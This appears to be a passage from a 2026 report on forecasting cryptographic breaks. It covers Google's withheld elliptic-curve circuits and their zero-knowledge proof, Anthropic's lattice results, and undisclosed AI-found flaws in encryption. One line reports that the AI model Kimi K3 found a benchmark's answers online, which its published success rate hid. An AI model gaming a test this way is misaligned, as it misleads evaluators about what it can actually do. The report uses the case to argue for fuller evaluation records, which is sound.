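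| Lower threshold in a developer's framework | Whether a model has reached the level below the most dangerous one | Six months for hacking at OpenAI | Faster progress shortens it; companies rewrite the thresholds |
| Developer's notice about a particular model | Whether the developer can still rule out a dangerous level | 25 days for hacking and about a month for biology at OpenAI | The model already exists |
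| Forecasts from trends or smaller models | Expected score on a test | Unreliable; errors of 6 to 38 percentage points | Misses sudden jumps, especially in single skills |
| Results of the best closed models | What open-weight models may soon do | Four to seven months for hacking | Misses unreleased models; theft would remove the delay |

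## How much should be published about a falling requirement?

When a requirement falls, the best compromise is probably to publish the new resource totals in a form outsiders can check and withhold the method. The method may not stay secret for long, though. Outsiders worked out what Google had withheld from its 2026 estimate for elliptic-curve cryptography within about three months. Publishing less than the totals also has drawbacks. In December 2026, two AI companies announced weaknesses in current cryptography without naming the algorithms, so defenders had to guess which of their systems were affected.

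Replacing encryption takes years, and few organisations will pay to do it based on an estimate nobody can check. The full method is the best evidence for an estimate, but publishing it also helps attackers. Publishing nothing is risky too. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* warns that people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may think they have a safety margin and wait.

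### Google's elliptic-curve estimate

Google's quantum team used to publish its methods in full. Gidney's 2025 paper on RSA-2048 gave enough detail for others to check the estimate and for several later teams to build on it, but that detail was also available to attackers.

The team changed its practice in March 2026, when it published an estimate for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which does much the same job as RSA with far shorter keys. One version of the calculation needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most demanding operations, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. Either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on the kind of hardware Gidney had assumed for RSA.

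The team allowed ten microseconds per operation plus 50% overhead, so 70 million operations take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. A machine can do half the work before it receives the key it has to break, which leaves 9 or 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes close to that long, ten minutes on average, to record a block of transactions, so a thief might be able to forge a payment while the real one was still waiting.

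Google published these totals but withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. The circuits were about ten times as efficient as the best published ones, by a measure that combines qubits and operations. The team compared its decision to how security researchers handle software flaws. Those researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a few months, or later if the flaw is hard to fix. Cryptocurrencies are very hard to fix because their users have to agree on any change.

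Withholding the circuits created another problem. Baseless estimates can damage confidence in a currency, and the team did not want readers to have to take its word. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. The proof worked as follows:

1. The team published a hash of its circuit, a short digital fingerprint that committed it to that exact circuit.
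2. A fixed rule used the circuit itself to generate 9,000 random test inputs, so the team could not pick easy ones.
3. A published program ran the secret circuit on these inputs and checked its size and its answers.
4. The team published a certificate that the program had run correctly, which anyone can verify.

### What the proof leaves to trust

The proof covers only the component of the calculation that uses the most resources. Deriving the totals for the whole algorithm takes a further step, which the team describes as straightforward. The number of physical qubits and the running time also depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Readers who doubt those assumptions can substitute their own, because the team published the logical totals.

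Passing 9,000 tests also doesn't prove that the circuit is always right. If it had to pass them all, a circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have practically no chance. One that was wrong on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, and a dishonest team could keep changing the circuit slightly and trying again. But such rare errors hardly matter here, because the attack needs right answers only on most inputs.

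The software was a more serious weakness. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. The company had exploited several bugs in Google's code and had no better circuit. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Still, for about two weeks, a dishonest team could have "proved" a much lower requirement than it had achieved.

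### How long the secret lasted

Gidney writes on a personal blog that the team "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". Circuits for elliptic curves use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as other quantum circuits, so an improvement to one tends to improve the others. A team that wants to keep one improvement secret therefore has to keep related results secret too. Outside researchers had uncovered the hidden improvement by June, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*.

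Google's announcement may have helped them, since researchers search harder once they know a better method exists. No publicly known machine could have run the circuits in 2026, so three months of secrecy probably did little to protect anyone. Publishing the totals did more good, because it warned cryptocurrency owners how far the requirement had fallen.

The Google paper describes Scott Aaronson as having "oscillated" between calling for complete secrecy and for full openness. In April, his *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* compared Google's choice to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and did not publish the result. Physicists had published openly on fission the year before. By November, Aaronson was arguing for prompt release of Anthropic's work on lattices. The two positions are compatible if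 the decision to publish depends on the danger. Google's circuits could one day break encryption that people use now, while the new lattice attack was far too slow to break anything.

### The lattice results

The results Anthropic published in late November concern lattice problems, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 16 November the company had privately sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Anthropic also told the US government.

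The secret leaked before the planned announcement. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major results in cryptography. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title to show that he knew it. Although nobody can work backwards from a hash, anyone can test a guess against it, and the next morning somebody used AI models to guess the title. Google's hash was safe from this kind of guessing because it was the hash of a whole circuit, which nobody could guess.

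Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours began. Anthropic published it that evening, with three others. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. The work the algorithm requires grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected. At the sizes people use, however, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks, which are themselves impractical.

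CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called the attack's resource requirements "galactic". Against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, Gidney's estimate for breaking RSA-2048 comes to about 2^33 of the most demanding operations. CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether that would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the standards, and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

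Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the less structured kind of lattice. CIRG counted these failures as meaningful evidence that the less structured kind is secure. It asked AI companies to report what they try, which systems withstand attack and how much effort they put into each. A forecaster learns much more from hearing that a strong model searched for months without finding a better attack than from hearing only that nobody has found one.

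### The withheld findings

The US government's warnings of 2 December concerned other discoveries, which affect cryptography now in use. The warnings were hard to reconcile with each other. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA, writing alone, warned of "a significant threat" on the same day that it joined two other agencies in playing down any immediate threat.

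On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and was still confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reads this as a comment on the published lattice work. In the statement, NIST called for faster migration and a review of how long current encryption will remain adequate, but did not name any weak algorithm or address the private findings.

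In the meantime, people tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, looked at which methods the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Valsorda thought RSA might be acceptable as a stopgap. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one widely used curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word more loosely than most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

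False rumours spread alongside these informed guesses. On 4 December Martin Shkreli claimed online that there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Such a proof would have implied a fast way to factor RSA keys without quantum hardware. OpenAI's Mark Chen publicly denied the claim. Outsiders had no good way to tell which claims to believe. On 1 December Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, dismissed talk of AI companies cracking encryption as "irresponsible rumor mongering". On 2 December the government confirmed that there were undisclosed discoveries, although nothing public shows that anybody has cracked RSA.

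In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

The missing names matter most to organisations that cannot migrate soon. Those that can will replace both RSA and elliptic curves with the same post-quantum standards, regardless of which is weaker. A hospital that needs a stopgap for five years has to choose between the two algorithms, and a wrong guess could leave it less secure. But naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and Google's experience suggests that they might not need long. The companies have not said whether their attack runs on ordinary computers. That possibility makes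 their caution easier to defend than Google's, because such an attack would not need a future machine.

### What withholding does to a trend

If researchers stop publishing improvements, the public estimates level off while the true requirement keeps falling. If the requirement halves every 1.3 years, roughly the average for RSA-2048 since 2012, the public figure will be about five times too high three years after all publication stops. In the earlier teaching example, where the number of qubits doubles every two years, a forecaster who starts from that figure will put the crossing date almost two years late, even with the right rate for future improvements. A forecaster who concludes from the silence that progress has stopped will put the date much later still.

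This may already affect the RSA series, which has been flat on Gidney's kind of hardware since May 2025. The main reason is probably that the best known method has reached its limit. But secrecy may also contribute, because Google's team now considers it prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, and techniques for elliptic curves can also help with RSA. From 2026 on, a flat series is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than before.

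Publishing the total requirement without the method avoids most of this error, because forecasters can still plot the totals. But it slows other researchers, who cannot combine a hidden method with their own. It also slows attackers who rely on published work, though it may have little effect on a well-funded group with its own secret methods.

Withholding the discovery dates deprives forecasters of useful information. Public knowledge would have been almost a year behind if the companies had found the weaknesses in January, but only weeks behind if they had found them in November. Even a rough date would help forecasters judge how far to trust other public estimates, and it is hard to see how it would help an attacker.

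The gap may soon grow. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The proposals include security clearances for researchers and a government "first look" at findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research. Soghoian thinks that stopping it is unwise and will not work. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A long pause would also end reports of failed attacks, which are the public's main evidence about which systems resist AI.

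Forecasters can still watch what informed organisations do. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward by years. Such decisions are expensive, so they are more credible than hints on social media. But companies copy each other, and some may have acted on the same rumours as everyone else.

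### Panels, private notice and totals

The three approaches below can be combined, and each has a possible counterpart for dangerous AI capabilities.

| Approach | Example in cryptography | Version for an AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Publish totals only | Google's elliptic-curve estimate | Publish the task, success rate, time and cost, but not the instructions or tools that made the model succeed |
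| Independent review panel | CIRG on the lattice papers | Outside experts see the full test records and publish their own verdict |
| Private notice to governments | The findings announced on 5 December | The developer warns agencies and the operators at risk before release |

The AI Security Institute's results on simulated networks already resemble the first approach, since they help defenders anticipate attacks without giving attackers a usable method. But a success rate published alone can mislead. For example, Kimi K3 found a benchmark's answers online, which its success rate alone would not have shown.

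A zero-knowledge proof would rarely solve this, because it needs a success test that a program can run. Some results in cryptography have such a test. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. For a result that only speeds up an attack, a computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what its authors intend. No program can check whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so the public has to rely on expert judgement.

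Review panels suit such cases best. CIRG had two weeks with the lattice results and published its verdict on the same day as the papers. The withheld findings had no comparable public verdict, and a week of guessing followed. This comparison somewhat overstates the panel's value, because the lattice papers were public and harmless, so other specialists could explain them too. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, did this the next day. A panel that reviewed secret findings would need more trust from the public, and the Hoskinson episode shows that briefing more people makes leaks more likely.

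A panel for AI could adopt CIRG's request for a record of effort. A model's results depend so heavily on its token budget that a report of it failing a test of a dangerous capability means little unless the budget is given. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could supply that figure if the company lets them publish it.

Private notice is the fastest approach and reveals the least to attackers. It works well when a few organisations can make the repair, as with software that updates automatically, but badly when thousands have to spend money for reasons they are not allowed to know. It also gives governments, including codebreaking agencies such as the NSA, information they may want to exploit. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA, and that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to comment.

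Some security researchers, including Google's Project Zero, partly prevent secrecy from going on too long by setting a strict deadline after which they publish a flaw. A fixed deadline for publishing full methods would be reckless if critical systems were still exposed, but a deadline for totals, affected algorithms and discovery dates would be much safer. The December statement sets no date for releasing any of these.
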